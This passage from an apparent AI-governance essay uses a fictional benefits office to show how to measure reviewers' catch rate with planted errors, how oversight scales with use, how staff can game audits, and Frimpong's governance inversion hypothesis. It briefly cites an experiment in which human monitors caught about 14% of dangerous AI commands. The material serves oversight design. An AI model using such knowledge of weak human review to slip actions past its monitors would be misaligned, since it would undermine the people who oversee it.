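Suppose Aldmere plants 100 wrong suspensions among its clerks' cases and the clerks reject 14. Their catch rate in the test is 14%, but they might have caught 11 or 18 of a different hundred. A confidence interval shows how far the true rate could plausibly be from the result. One good method for small samples, the Wilson interval, uses this formula:

(x + z²/2 ± z × √(x(n − x)/n + z²/4)) ÷ (n + z²)

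Here x is the number of errors caught, n is the number planted, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With 14 errors caught out of 100, the calculation is:

(15.92 ± 7.07) ÷ 103.84 = 8.5% to 22.1%

The 95% confidence interval for the true catch rate is therefore about 9% to 22%. If Aldmere repeated the test many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate.

This is precise enough for the most important decision, which is whether the office should rely on the clerks as its main protection. It should not, because even at 22% they would miss more than three-quarters of wrong suspensions. But the estimate is too imprecise to show a modest improvement. If the clerks had a day's training and then caught 20 out of another 100, the new interval would run from 13% to 29%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. A larger test narrows the range. Anthropic's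 experiment with 1,053 dangerous commands found a similar catch rate, 13.6%, with an interval of only about 12% to 16%.

The formula assumes the planted errors are independent and resemble real ones. If one careful clerk caught 12 of the 14, the result depends heavily on who was working, and the true uncertainty is greater than the formula gives. If the planted errors are cruder than the system's own mistakes, the test will overstate how well the clerks catch real errors. The office also needs to count the correct suspensions the clerks reject, because a clerk who rejected everything would catch all 100 errors.

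Planting errors can change how people work. Aldmere's system normally gets 20 of every 1,000 suspensions wrong. Adding 100 errors to one batch of 1,000 would raise the error rate from 2% to about 11%, and clerks who kept finding mistakes would probably start looking harder. Adding ten to each batch raises the rate only to 3%, but the office needs ten batches to complete the test. It must also keep any planted suspension that a clerk misses from reaching a real claimant.

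### If use grew a hundredfold

A structure can pass every test today and fail after the organisation expands its use of AI. An organisation can apply the Stanford essay's question about a hundredfold increase in use by asking who would review the extra decisions, stop the system, investigate a failure and answer to the people affected. The essay uses the term "accountability elasticity" for how much these capacities grow as the system grows. If an office made 100 times as many decisions but only doubled its reviewers, review capacity would grow by 100% and decisions by 9,900%, giving an elasticity of about 0.01.

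Automatic logs and automated checks can grow with use at little cost, but safeguards that depend on people's time cannot. If Aldmere received 15,000 claims a day and its clerks could still assess only 110 by hand, each day of an outage would add 14,890 claims to the backlog. Its fallback would then exist only on paper, and its complaints line would have the same problem.

For some safeguards, lower elasticity does not necessarily widen the gap between what an institution does and what it can answer for, although the essay says it always does. One switch can stop 15,000 decisions as easily as 150, but each minute of delay does far more harm at the larger scale. The precision of a random sample depends mainly on its size, so 100 planted errors measure reviewers' catch rate about as precisely at a national agency as in a small office. The agency can measure that rate as cheaply as Aldmere can,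 but it must spend much more to hire enough reviewers to catch real errors.

### Gaming and cost

Once people know how an organisation measures them, they may improve their scores without improving their work. Wright and colleagues mention research on air pollution that found false data from both companies and their auditors. Gerchick and colleagues warn of "discrimination-hacking" in hiring, where an auditor picks the data or model that gives the most favourable ratio.

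Adapting to a test does more harm with some tests than others. A team that practises stopping the system to do well in a drill gets better at stopping it, as the organisation wants. But clerks may learn to recognise planted errors by something the errors share, such as the type of claimant number, without getting better at finding real ones. Similarly, a call centre that recognised test callers' telephone numbers could give those callers special treatment. Organisations should therefore vary tests that staff can learn to recognise, let outsiders design some of them, and avoid tying bonuses to the results.

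Testing also takes time that staff could spend on claims. A rough annual budget for one system at Aldmere might be:

- 15 minutes to call the owner
- six hours for a stop drill, with six people taking part for an hour
- two and a half hours for five test complaints
- ten hours to reconstruct five decisions
- 22 hours to write and review 100 planted errors

The total is about 40 hours, or a week of one person's work. That is little for a system that can stop people's income, but a bank with 300 systems would need about seven full-time staff. The bank could avoid most of this work by fully testing only its riskiest systems and calling the owners of the rest, since even a short call can show that an owner left a year ago.

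### Whether more governance can mean less control

Frimpong makes a more fundamental objection. His governance inversion hypothesis is that growing regulatory pressure may make governance more visible while weakening an organisation's control of its AI systems. This goes further than decoupling, in which formal structures are disconnected from the work, because Frimpong argues that adding structures can itself reduce control.

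He proposes four mechanisms. Authority fragments as legal, compliance, ethics and technology departments each get a share. Symbolic bodies multiply because they show outsiders that the organisation is responsible. Control moves to outside suppliers while the organisation remains answerable for the results. Finally, people with overlapping roles delay action because they fear liability or are unsure who may decide. He expects the effect to be strongest where AI is complex, suppliers are powerful and nobody inside has a clear right of veto.

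Corven illustrates the first and last of these mechanisms. If its digital steering committee was set up to improve oversight of technology, the reform took the switch away from the person best placed to use it. But Corven is invented, and Frimpong does not test the mechanisms either. His paper is conceptual, building on earlier theory and research, and he calls its propositions exploratory. The most direct evidence he cites is a 2026 study he co-wrote, which found that AI governance roles were often advisory and short of resources. Such roles could be useless and still not have reduced anyone's control.

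Even a clear correlation would be hard to interpret. Regulators put the most pressure on banks and hospitals, which are large, complicated and dependent on suppliers, so these organisations might have less control of their systems regardless of the rules. It is particularly doubtful that regulation causes the third mechanism, since many companies rent AI models only because they cannot afford to build them.

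Formal rules can also help. Knight Capital had too few formal procedures, and a written rule about when to disconnect could have saved it hundreds of millions of dollars. Britain's regime for senior managers adds paperwork but concentrates responsibility in named people. A rule's effect probably depends on whether it gives someone the power to act or makes them get another person's agreement first. Frimpong does not oppose regulation, and he wants regulators to assess whether organisations can actually intervene in their systems.

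Organisations could supply some of the missing evidence by running drills that time how long it takes to stop an AI system, before and after each change to their governance. If a new committee lengthens that time from 20 minutes to two days, it has reduced control, however good its advice is. The organisation could then return the power to stop the system to the person on duty and keep the committee to review decisions afterwards. Researchers could compare these times between similar companies that are and are not subject to a new rule, which would test the hypothesis far better than counting committees.
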